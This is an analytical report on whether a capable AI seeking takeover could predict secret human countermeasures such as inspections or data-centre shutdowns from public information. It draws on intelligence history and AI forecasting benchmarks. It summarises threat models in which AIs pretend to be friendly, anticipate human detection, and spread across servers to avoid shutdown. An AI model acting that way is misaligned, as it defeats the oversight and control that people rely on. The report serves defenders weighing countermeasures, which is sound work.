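# Could an AI work out human plans from public information alone?

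## What the argument claims and what it needs to be true

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world, or a vital part of it, against the wishes of the people who built and run them. Governments, regulators and AI companies can plan countermeasures, such as inspections, shutdowns, or cuts to power and network access. They may want to keep some of these plans secret so that a hostile AI cannot prepare for them. According to the argument, secrecy may not help because a capable enough AI could work out the plans from institutions' public behavior, doctrine (their stated principles for responding) and incentives, without intercepting messages or stealing files.

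In this report, "the defender" means the human institution, or group of institutions, that plans a countermeasure. "The predictor" means the AI system that tries to anticipate what the defender will do.

Suppose an authority has one inspection team and two data centres to watch. A hostile AI can act at either one. It gains 10 if it acts at the first and 6 if it acts at the second, but nothing if the team is at the centre where it acts. The units are arbitrary, and the authority loses whatever the AI gains.

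The authority's option set is the list of actions it could really carry out: send the team to the first site, or send it to the second. A law might empower the authority to inspect both sites on the same day, but with only one team that action is not in the option set. A fixed plan, or pure strategy in game theory, always picks the same action in the same situation. "Always guard the more valuable site" is a fixed plan that looks sensible, but an AI can guess it knowing only that there is one team, that the first site is worth more, and that authorities tend to protect what is worth most. The AI then acts at the second site and collects 6. If the authority switched to always guarding the second site, an AI that guessed the switch would collect 10. Choosing between the sites at random, with the right odds, does better than either fixed plan, though it does not bring the loss to zero.

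### The four premises

For secrecy to fail in this way, four things have to be true:

1. Most of what determines the defender's response is public.
2. A capable AI could infer the response from that public material.
3. The inference is precise enough, and comes early enough, to act on.
4. Acting on it defeats the response.

The argument needs most of the material to be public, because if the deciding facts are private, the AI needs a spy or a hacked server, and ordinary security is the right defence. But "most" is imprecise. The argument depends on how far the remaining private facts could change the answer, and even a few can change it completely. Suppose that the authority's budget, legal powers, staff list and past inspections are all public, and that the director chooses each day's site by tossing a coin. Nearly everything about the inspection is then public, but the AI cannot work out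 from it where the team will go, because that depends on the coin toss.

Public material is also useless until someone puts it together. David Omand, formerly Britain's security and intelligence coordinator, gave an example in his 2005 lecture *Reflections on Secret Intelligence*. During the Falklands campaign, British analysts searched frantically for the size of the runway at Port Stanley, which was crucial to estimating what the Argentine forces could do. The information was not secret, since British taxpayers had paid for the extra hard-standing as a civil project, but it had never reached the defence intelligence database. Omand attributes this to too few people trying to keep up with too much information. An AI that could read everything would remove that obstacle. It is less clear whether reading everything is enough to foresee a decision because, unlike the size of the runway, the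 site of next week's inspection may not be settled yet.

The argument also needs the AI's forecast to be precise and timely. An AI that knows only that the authority will inspect somewhere cannot choose between the two data centres, and an AI that works out the site an hour after the team arrives is no better off. Meeting both requirements is hard because evidence about a decision tends to build up as the decision approaches, so a forecast is likely to stay vague until late. An early forecast can also become outdated because, as Lowenthal (2011) points out in explaining why intelligence analysis is difficult, humans can always change direction.

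The last premise is the easiest to overlook. A correct prediction hurts the defender only if knowing what is coming gives the AI a better move, and some defences work even when the opponent knows about them. If the authority had a second inspection team, for example, the AI could know the whole schedule and still gain nothing at either site.

All four premises have to hold for the same countermeasure. If each has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole argument has about a 41 percent chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The argument may also hold for some countermeasures and not others. The legal route a government would use to close a data centre might satisfy all four premises, while the hour of a raid might fail the one about precision. Even where the argument fails, secrecy may not work, because the AI may still steal the plan.

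### Three versions of the claim

"The AI knows the plan" could mean several things, which differ a lot in how much they ask of the AI:

- In the exact version, the AI knows the action and the time. The team will be at the first data centre at ten on Tuesday.
- In the odds version, the AI knows the option set and rough probabilities. The team will go to one of the two sites, and about seven times in ten it goes to the first.
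- In the outline version, the AI knows only the general kind of response. The authority will send inspectors and will probably not cut the power.

Supporting the exact version requires cases in which someone reconstructed a particular, dated decision from open material, or a tested record of predicting one institution's choices. Forecasting contests are more relevant to the odds version, since forecasters there attach probabilities to events and the organisers score them afterwards. The outline version requires much less evidence. Laws, budgets and past crises often indicate the general kind of response, and an attentive newspaper reader could probably predict it much of the time. It would be a mistake to plan as though the exact version were true after establishing only the outline version. A defender would also be mistaken to conclude that the AI lacks useful odds because nobody could predict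 the exact day and hour.

Judging the odds version requires a way to tell a good forecast from a lucky or obvious one. The simplest forecast is the base rate, how often an outcome has happened in comparable past cases. If the authority sent its team to the first site on 70 of the last 100 inspection days, the base rate for the first site is 70 percent. Anyone with the records can calculate this number without any insight into the authority.

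The Brier score measures how far forecasts fall from what happened. For each question, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the forecast probability for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. In the two-site case, a forecast of 70 percent for the first site scores 0.09 on days when the team goes there and 0.49 on days when it does not. If the authority keeps to its habit, an AI that repeats the base rate every day will average 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49).

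So a score of 0.21 would show that the AI had counted past inspections. It would have to score lower to show that it had learned something about the particular day from the news or the authority's recent behaviour. How much lower a very capable AI could score is disputed. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman expect that, past some point in the future, even sophisticated forecasters do no better than simple rules of thumb.

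### Leaks and inferences, secrets and mysteries

A leak occurs when secret information reaches the predictor through theft, interception, betrayal or carelessness. Inference without a leak means working out a secret plan from evidence that was never secret. Professional intelligence work mixes the two. Omand defines secret intelligence by its target, "information that others wish to remain hidden", and lists intercepted communications, defectors and satellite reconnaissance among its traditional sources. He adds that analysts have always used diplomatic reporting too, that they increasingly use open sources, and that in future they will also use patterns in large data sets. The argument about AI concerns only what could be inferred from the open material alone.

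Suppose the AI learns that the inspectors have hotel rooms near the second data centre. This is a leak if a hotel clerk sold it the booking, but an inference if it read the travel spending that the authority publishes every week. Encryption, staff vetting and closed networks make leaks harder but do nothing about the published figures. To deal with inference, the authority has to change what it does in public or adopt a plan that does not depend on surprise. Someone who later discovers that an AI anticipated an inspection may find it hard to tell whether it relied on a leak or an inference, so a successful prediction supports the argument only if they can rule out a leak.

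Writers on intelligence also distinguish between secrets and mysteries. Lord Butler's 2004 review of British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction contains a well-known version of this distinction, which Geopolitic.ro (2024) quotes. The review classed the enemy's order of battle and intentions as secrets, which intelligence can in principle uncover. It classed a leader's reaction in particular circumstances as a mystery, which analysts can judge but cannot know. Gregory Treverton and Bryan Gabbard, in a 2008 report for the American research organisation RAND, similarly divide questions into puzzles and mysteries. A puzzle has an answer that somebody with the right access could obtain, and their example is whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Mysteries are "future and contingent", and no information could settle them definitively.

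A commentary for Fox News makes the same point with Macbeth. Lady Macbeth could not know whether her husband would kill the king because he did not yet know himself, so a spy in the castle would have found no secret to steal.

The writers differ slightly on what separates a secret from a mystery. Butler's review also counted what a leader truly believes as a mystery, although a belief is a present fact about somebody's mind. For judging plans, it is more useful to distinguish what someone has decided from what nobody has decided yet. An inspection schedule in a locked drawer is a secret, but if the director chooses the site each morning, next Tuesday's site is a mystery until Tuesday.

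Countermeasures against an AI takeover would probably involve many mysteries. A government might have a written contingency plan for shutting down data centres, and that plan would be a secret. Whether a minister would sign the order, with the evidence unclear and half the economy running on those data centres, is a mystery, because no minister has faced that situation. The AI could not steal the answer, so it would have to rely on judgement, which normally yields probabilities. This moves the argument from the exact version towards the odds version without refuting it. An undecided question can still have a nearly certain answer, as when the option set contains only one action that the minister could accept.

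The decision also depends partly on what the predictor does. In *Risks and Riddles*, an essay for Smithsonian magazine, Treverton observes that terrorists adapt to the gaps in a country's defences, and that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 arrived at their plan because they had found such gaps in American aviation security. A hostile AI could similarly exploit human decisions by choosing when and how to act, waiting for circumstances in which the defender's reaction was unusually easy to predict. Being unpredictable in most situations might therefore protect a defender less than their average unpredictability would suggest.

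Treverton also thinks that mysteries often come with too much information rather than too little. Before the attacks, the clues to the hijackers' plan lay among too many other threat scenarios, and warnings from FBI agents in Minneapolis and Phoenix went unexplored. An AI could read more than an office of analysts, but that doesn't show it could pick out the clues that matter before the event.

### Where the parts of the argument appear

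The argument above is a reconstruction, since no published text appears to set out all four premises together. Three well-known treatments of AI takeover contain parts of it. They are mainly about strategic superiority, meaning an AI's ability to get its way against human opposition, rather than about predicting secret human plans.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that could matter to an AI seeking control of the world. One is strategizing, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, describes as a skill for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. An AI that met this standard would presumably be very good at anticipating people. But this definition gives no reason to think that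 a particular AI will meet the standard, or that public information would be enough for it to work out people's plans.

In the covert preparation phase of Bostrom's takeover scenario, the AI pretends to be friendly and develops "a robust plan for achieving its long-term goals", as quoted in the blog summary Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020). If a robust plan is one that works against many possible human responses, then the more robust it is, the less the AI needs to know which response is coming. Bostrom's conclusion about what a superintelligence would achieve applies only "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". The dispute over inference is about whether a secret countermeasure could be such a measure, so citing Bostrom's conclusion cannot settle it.

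*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of the book, in which he objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. His objection applies most to the premise that an AI can defeat the response by acting on what it has inferred, since the AI might understand a countermeasure perfectly and still have no way around it.

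Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, comes closest to stating the argument in a single line. Summarising Bostrom, he describes an AI that makes better plans than humans could imagine and avoids any takeover attempt "that humans might be able to detect and stop". To do that, the AI would need some idea of what humans can detect and how they would respond. Karnofsky does not say how it would learn this, and he later says that the danger does not depend on such superhuman abilities.

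Karnofsky's own case rests on the number of AIs. He assumes, for illustration, that AI with roughly human abilities arrives around 2036. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equivalent to roughly 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. People who noticed the threat could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. In his scenario, the AIs respond by acquiring property and servers that are safe from shutdown, recruiting human allies and spreading across several sites. They need to know the human plans only in outline to do this, because an AI that expects humans to target the servers has reason to spread out even if it doesn't know which building they would enter first.

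Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a separate claim, about how well humans can predict AI, that is easy to mistake for part of this argument. They use the chess program Stockfish 17 as an example in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an answer on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human opponent cannot predict Stockfish's moves, since that would require playing at least as well as it does, but can easily predict that it will win. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect that as AI systems that steer events in the real world get smarter, their exact actions will become harder to predict and their success easier to predict.

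This claim is about humans predicting the AI, and it does not imply that the AI can predict the humans. A chess program of this kind looks for moves that hold up against the best replies it can find, so it can win without knowing which reply its opponent will choose. Both players can also see the whole board, so chess has no equivalent of an inspection schedule in a locked drawer. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about who would win and still doubt that the AI would know the authority's plans beforehand, since it might win by having good answers to all of them.

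## Checking what public evidence has revealed about secret plans

The exact version of the claim, that an AI would know both the action and its timing, needs support from cases where outsiders reconstructed a particular decision from open material. Outsiders have worked out several famous government secrets from evidence such as an army's building habits, a gap in the physics journals, share prices and a party newspaper. The part of the secret they uncovered varied from case to case, and in some cases the evidence was less public than the usual accounts suggest.

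### Routines

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. The planners named the operation after Anadyr, a town in the far northeast of Siberia, hid the destination from their own units and gave some of them winter clothing (Heitchue, 2022). But they did not try to hide the missile sites from the air. On October 14 a U-2, an American high-altitude spy plane, photographed them. Within a week analysts had identified at least one missile regiment at two launch sites near San Cristobal, each with eight missiles and four launchers, according to the State Department's *Joint Evaluation of Soviet Missile Threat in Cuba*.

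The analysts could recognize what they saw because Soviet crews built to a standard layout. A caption in the National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* describes the "characteristic Star of David pattern" of a finished site for the SA-2, a Soviet antiaircraft missile. Nuclear missile sites also had a regular form. The site studied in the CIA's *San Cristobal MRBM Launch Site 3 Cuba* did not show every element, so photo interpreters combined data from several sites to describe a typical one.

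In *Essence of Decision* (1971), the political scientist Graham Allison used the Cuban crisis to explain this kind of behavior. His organizational-process model treats a government as a collection of loosely allied organizations that act mainly through existing procedures. An army or a ministry prepares for a limited number of standard situations and rehearses a routine for each. Leaders can start or choose between these routines, but they can rarely redesign one during a crisis. The simplest forecast is therefore that an organization will keep doing roughly what it has been doing. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Model II The Organizational Process Model* applies this to the Soviet units in Cuba, which failed to conceal their sites because they followed the procedures they used at home.

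Routines also limit the options leaders have. In Allison's account, the Tsar could not order a partial mobilization in 1914 because the Russian army could only mobilize fully or not at all. Routines similarly limited President Kennedy's options in October 1962, when his advisers wanted a small "surgical" air strike on the missiles in Cuba. The Air Force started from an existing plan for a massive attack on the island, and American manuals classed the missiles as mobile, which seemed to require heavy bombing. The small strike became a real option in the second week, when officials established that moving the missiles would take six days. An outsider who knew the plan and the manuals could have worked out which options Kennedy had in the first week. Predicting his choice would have been much harder, because he and most of his advisers initially preferred an air strike, but he then chose a naval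 blockade.

Allison's model is more useful for deciding where to look for regularities than for forecasting. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the internal logic of this model and his two others and concluded that all three need substantial reformulation.

Cuba is also weak evidence about what public material can reveal. The photographs came from a spy plane, and the analysts had Soviet missile manuals from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States. The case does show that an organization whose leaders guard a plan well can still expose it through the habits of its lower ranks. Since companies now sell satellite images of construction sites, an AI could look for such habits without a spy plane.

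### Silence

In 1940 the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, Flyorov looked through foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and he noticed that the leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission altogether. They were unlikely to have all lost interest in the most exciting subject in physics at the same time, so Flyorov concluded from their silence that they were working on it in secret. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

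Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun to withhold papers on fission in 1940 to keep them from Germany, and he inferred a secret programme from the missing papers. Only a reader who knew how much these physicists normally published could have drawn that inference. He could conclude that a programme probably existed, but he could not work out the design, the factories or the schedule. The Soviet government did not depend on his letter, because its spies had obtained British documents about the bomb in 1941.

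A defender could make the same mistake. If an authority publishes its inspectors' travel spending every week but stops just before a raid, the gap may reveal more than the figures would have.

### Prices

Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, wanted to know which material fuelled the new hydrogen bomb, but his colleague Herman Kahn refused to tell him. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, quotes Alchian's recollections of how he tried to find out. His four candidates were lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. He looked up the producers of each in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. People who know or suspect that a firm is supplying a large weapons programme will buy its shares because they expect its profits to rise. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had risen far more than the others. Alchian circulated a memorandum, and within days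 RAND told him to withdraw it.

Lithium was the right answer. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded its first hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel in Castle Bravo, still its largest nuclear test. The memorandum is lost, so Newhard rebuilt the study from prices in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lithium Corporation shares rose from $5.125 at the end of 1953 to $8.875 on the last trading day before the test and $13.125 on March 23. They returned 461 percent in 1954, compared with 61 to 64 percent for the three other producers in the study and 43 percent for the Dow Jones index.

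These numbers support the method better than they support the anecdote. Alchian remembered the share rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, and writing his memorandum in January. In Newhard's data, the share fell to a low of $3.50 in September 1953 and ended the year slightly below where it had started. If Alchian wrote the memorandum in January, most of the rise had not happened yet.

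Lithium's role was also less secret than the anecdote suggests. On January 28, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb. Demand from makers of grease and ceramics was also growing, which gave investors an ordinary reason to buy. Newhard adds that the rise before the test is consistent with trading by insiders. If so, the public prices Alchian used were informative because they reflected leaked information, and better security could have prevented his inference.

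Even if the anecdote is entirely true, Alchian picked one material from a list of four, and a random guess would have been right a quarter of the time. His method gave no information about the bomb's design or the date of the test.

### Published science

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from open literature. It gave the job to a total of three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and had no weapons experience or access to classified information. By 1967 they had a detailed design for a plutonium implosion bomb, and the laboratory's experts judged that it would probably work, with an explosive power similar to the Hiroshima bomb's.

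Of these cases, this one has the best control over leaks, because the laboratory decided what the physicists could see. But when the physicists needed an experiment, they described it on paper and weapons experts estimated the result, which is help that a reader in a library would lack. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

The physicists succeeded because the same equations constrain every bomb design, so two groups that never communicate can arrive at similar ones. An AI could also use physics to work out how long a data centre can run without outside power, and so how quickly a power cut would take effect, but not whether a minister will order one.

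### Official language

The economists Julian TszKin Chan and Weifeng Zhong introduced the Policy Change Index in 2018. It uses the text of the *People's Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party. The party uses the paper to tell officials and the public what matters, so a change in what editors put on the front page may come before a change in policy.

Chan and Zhong train a neural network on five years of articles to predict which ones appeared on the front page, then test it on articles from the following quarter. If the editors' priorities have stayed the same, the network should do about as well on the new articles as on held-back articles from the five-year period. If they have shifted, it will make more mistakes. The index is the gap between the two scores, so a high value means the old pattern no longer fits.

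The index runs from 1951, and its peaks correspond to major turns such as the Great Leap Forward, the Cultural Revolution and the economic reforms that began in 1978. This record is encouraging, but it is a weak test of foresight because Chan and Zhong built the index long after most of these events and could compare it with a history they already knew. China has also had only a handful of major policy turns since 1951, whereas researchers can score machine forecasts of court rulings over thousands of cases. The index also doesn't show what the new policy will be. Someone has to read and interpret the articles that the network misjudged, and even then they learn only the direction of policy within a quarter or so, which supports the outline version of the claim.

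The method depends on the government needing to prepare people for what it is about to do. A plan that needs the cooperation of thousands of officials would probably leave traces in official language, but one that six people can carry out might not.

### When past practice misled

On September 19, 1962, less than four weeks before the U-2 photographed the missile sites, the US Intelligence Board issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate on Cuba, SNIE 85-3-62. Sherman Kent, who headed the office that produced it, later defended the estimate and reprinted its conclusions in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), an article for the CIA's journal. The estimators considered the possibility that the Soviet Union would put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and wrote that it could gain considerable military advantage from doing so. But they wrongly decided against that possibility because they thought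 it was incompatible with Soviet practice and policy.

The estimators reasoned sensibly that Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises and must have known how furious Americans were about a communist government in Cuba. Allison's simplest forecasting rule, that tomorrow will resemble yesterday, works well for the layout of a missile site because crews repeat the same drill many times. Much the same rule failed when the estimators applied it to a decision that a few men in Moscow were making for the first time.

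Kent argues that outsiders can usually predict a government if its leader is sane, has to consult advisers, respects the country's traditional interests and is well informed. These conditions rule out most options. But such a leader can still make a serious mistake, and Kent thought Khrushchev had misjudged how the United States would react. "We could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake", he writes. This is a problem for any predictor that works from incentives. A situation may have only one or two good responses but many bad ones, so an institution's blunders are harder to predict than its good decisions. A very capable AI could try to model the blunders too, but it would need evidence about how the particular institution goes wrong.

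Doctrine was no better as a substitute for knowing the people involved. Kent describes an intelligence service that set up an imitation Kremlin staff that included some former communists. The staff soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which he thought no actual Soviet leader would have considered. An AI that simulated a ministry from its published principles could fail in the same way.

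John McCone, the director of the CIA, did get Cuba right, and repeatedly warned that the estimate's conclusion was wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). As Defense Media Network explains, the arrival of SA-2 antiaircraft missiles could mean that the Soviets were bringing in something they needed to hide from U-2s. The estimators knew about the same missiles but thought they were there to protect Castro's government. Both interpretations fit the evidence, and reading more would not have settled the matter in September because, by Kent's account, the few reports that pointed clearly to nuclear missiles had not yet arrived. In *The Perils of Analysis* (2007), Michael Douglas Smith is less forgiving than Kent and concludes that being aware of mental traps is not enough to avoid them.

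Israel made a similar mistake in 1973. Its military intelligence believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. This assumption, which Israelis came to call "the concept", rested partly on good secret reporting about Egyptian thinking. But President Anwar Sadat had since decided on a limited war to cross the Suez Canal, which did not require those weapons. Israeli analysts saw Egyptian troops massing along the canal and thought they were on an exercise, because Egypt had held many there. On October 5 the analysts still considered war unlikely. The clear warning came from a spy that night, and Egypt and Syria attacked the next day.

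Here the base rate was misleading, because Egypt had made large troop movements look routine. A defender could mislead an AI in the same way by holding visible drills that usually lead to nothing.

Single episodes can mislead, so a longer record is useful. At the end of the 1960s, Abbot Smith's *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* looked back on almost twenty years of US estimates, which he had helped to write. He believed the estimates had given advance notice of every important new Soviet weapons system in that period. In 1954, for example, the estimators expected a Soviet intercontinental missile by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest, and it became operational in 1960. In 1965 they reasoned from Soviet needs alone that a new nuclear-powered submarine would carry perhaps 6 to 12 missiles. The first one appeared in 1966 with 16 launch tubes.

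The estimators did worse at predicting decisions. Before the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, intelligence papers described an invasion as possible but did not call it likely. The estimators also misjudged numbers, putting the Soviet long-range missile force too high around 1961 and too low in later years. They had secret sources, so human analysts restricted to public evidence would presumably have done no better.

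### Which inferences people retell

Flyorov and Alchian are famous because they were right, and a collection of such successes cannot show how often inferences like theirs succeed. Suppose that 200 people had each picked one of Alchian's four metals at random. About 50 would have correctly picked lithium, and any of them could have told an impressive story afterwards. Nobody would have repeated the stories of the other 150. Because of this selection effect, the cases people remember are not a fair sample of the attempts.

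Hindsight also makes the few good reports within a case look obvious. The CIA's inspector general searched the reports from human observers in Cuba and listed eight that could relate to the nuclear missiles. Kent thought that only two or three of them should have alarmed anyone, out of more than a thousand items from the previous six months. He also points out that the reports as a whole contained support for almost any hypothesis.

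The selection runs the other way for official estimates, because important readers notice the ones that go badly wrong and forget the rest, as Abbot Smith complains. He once tried to calculate a score for all the estimates and gave up. They contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them easy, and he compares a high score on the easy ones to the batting average of a major league team playing amateurs. Many others depended on a condition that was never met, such as a policy that the United States did not adopt, so nobody could check them.

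A fair test would count every attempt, record each prediction before the event and compare the results with a base rate. Of the cases here, only the Nth Country Experiment comes close, because the laboratory set the task in advance and would have learned from a failure too.

### Leaks that look like inference

On January 3, 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. In the days before, a new account on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, bet roughly $30,000 that Maduro would lose power by the end of the month, and made a profit of about $400,000. Warships had been gathering in the Caribbean for months, so public evidence did point to some kind of American action. But no public evidence pointed to that week in particular, and large, late bets on one subject from a new account suggest inside knowledge. The bets are therefore very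 weak evidence that people can infer the date of a raid from public information.

On October 10, 1962, four days before a U-2 flight photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, Senator Kenneth Keating announced that there were six missile bases there. He refused to give CIA Director John McCone details, according to War on the Rocks' *Discovering Soviet Missiles in Cuba*, and partisan suspicion made Kennedy's officials more inclined to dismiss the idea. Without knowing his source, we can't use his claim as evidence on whether secret plans can be inferred from public information.

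The Soviets deliberately made some true information public. Clark (2021) describes how Soviet intelligence passed accurate details of the deployment to Cuban exile groups in the United States, knowing that American analysts distrusted those groups. The analysts dismissed the reports. An AI that reads everything would face the same problem if a defender mixed its real plans with rumours from discredited sources.

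The best way to distinguish inference from public evidence from inside knowledge is to control what the predictor can see, as the Livermore laboratory did. Where that is impossible, asking for the predictor's reasoning helps. Flyorov could point to the journals and Alchian to the prices, so someone else could check whether their conclusions followed from the same material, whereas a winning bet doesn't show how the bettor reached the conclusion.

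### What reveals which part of a plan

A plan has several parts, and different evidence is relevant to each. These include capability, which is what the defender can physically do, and the trigger, which is the event that starts the plan.

| Part of the plan | Evidence that tends to reveal it | What happened in the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Published science, purchases, share prices, construction, sudden silence | Mostly good: the Livermore design, lithium, new Soviet weapons. Poor on numbers of missiles. |
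| Option set | Standard procedures, existing plans, equipment, legal powers | Good: the 1962 estimate listed the missiles, although it rejected them. |
| Trigger | Doctrine, public commitments, past reactions | Mixed: Israel relied on a condition for war that Sadat had dropped. |
| Target | Troop movements, building work, supply routes | Good once preparations were visible, as at the Suez Canal, but analysts could still mistake them for a drill. |
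| Timing | Deadlines, notices to third parties, late preparations | Usually poor: Israel had hours of warning, and from a spy. |

The cases broadly support the view that public evidence shows capabilities and routines better than it shows what leaders will decide and when. Capabilities take years to build and involve many people, and routines repeat, whereas a leader can make or reverse a decision in an afternoon. But part of the difference may come from how people score predictions, since "the Soviets could have this missile by 1960" is easier to get right than "they will invade on Tuesday". The sample of cases is also small and far from random.

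The pattern suggests that an AI could learn that the authority has only one inspection team, how the team travels and what it does on arrival. The AI would have much more trouble learning which site the team will visit on a given day, unless the authority's choice of sites follows a strong habit.

Timing becomes public when a plan obliges somebody to warn outsiders. In 1958, Newhard reports, the US Atomic Energy Commission was keeping the dates of its Pacific nuclear tests secret while the civil aviation agency broadcast uncoded messages telling pilots when the area would be dangerous. A commission spokesman defended the broadcasts by arguing that telling people to stay away was not the same as saying that a test had occurred. An authority planning to cut the power to a data centre would have the same problem if it had to warn a hospital on the same line.

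## Measuring how well machines forecast world events now

Forecasting contests avoid the selection effect that distorts the historical cases, because the organisers record every forecast before the event and score them all afterwards. Since 2024, several contests have compared AI systems with skilled humans. Their results are mainly evidence about the odds version of the claim, which is that the AI knows rough probabilities.

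### Bots against professionals

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probabilities of future events and earn points for accuracy. In its FutureEval series, AI forecasting programs, or bots, compete with ten professionals whom Metaculus selects largely for their past accuracy on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the round from January to April 2026, in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals forecast 99 of those questions.

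Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It picked the ten best bots for a team based only on their results on questions the professionals had not seen, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the questions both sides answered. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The professionals had three days for each question and could read one another's comments, while the bots had an hour and a half.

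Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score. When the answer to a question turns out to be yes, the score is:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(b / h)

Here b is the probability of "yes" from the bot team, h is the probability from the human team, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the bots gave 60 percent and the professionals 70 percent, the score is −15.4. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a positive score means the bots did better. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply. If the bots had instead given 5 percent, the score would be −264, so a few questions can move a season's average.

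Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published the latest average on December 1.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
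| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

An average of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent of the probability that the professionals gave it. If the professionals gave it 70 percent, the bots would have given it about 57 percent, compared with 69.8 percent at an average of −0.26. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is too large to attribute to luck, since the two intervals do not overlap.

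The results of the last two seasons are consistent with the teams being equal, but they do not show that they are. The spring interval includes zero, but also a lead of almost 5 points for the professionals and one of more than 2 for the bots. For the summer, Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally skilled, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 about 94 percent of the time. It does not mean that the teams are 94 percent likely to be equal. The p-value also implies a wider interval than the one for spring, so the true size of the summer gap is less certain, even though the measured gap was smaller.

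The professionals look better in some other comparisons. In the spring they beat the bot team on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot that season, and four of ten did so in the summer.

Combining bots into teams did not help much. In spring, teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, compared with −4.51 for the top bot alone, and larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An AI that could run millions of copies of itself would have no weaker members, but the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

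These teams did better than Metaculus' projections for ordinary AI models would suggest. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could surpass the professionals by mid-2027. That projection is based on models that all use one standard prompt, while the best bots add software that searches repeatedly, breaks a question into parts and combines several forecasts. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus' research, estimates that good software of this kind improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

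### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is the most popular tournament for humans on the forecasting site Metaculus. AI systems can enter but cannot win prizes. Each season has about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal or whether the United States will attack Iran. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. Forecasters on Metaculus then gave a bot a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup.

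As of August 20, with the summer tournament still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, and the best human had 621. Other bots were in fourth and fifth place, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings but compares such results to exhibition matches. De Neufville works with Preseen, so his caution goes against his own interest.

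With fifty questions, luck can affect the rankings a lot. Only two of the humans who finished in the top ten in spring were in the top ten when Alexander looked at the summer standings, and only two of the AI systems had repeated their spring success. The Cup supports the view that the best AI systems are among the best forecasters, but it can't show whether they are ahead of the best humans.

### ForecastBench

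The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. It generates "dataset" questions automatically from statistical series such as share prices, and takes "market" questions from sites where people bet on or estimate the chances of events.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. In October 2025, the institute measured how fast the models were improving. If that trend continued in a straight line, they would reach parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

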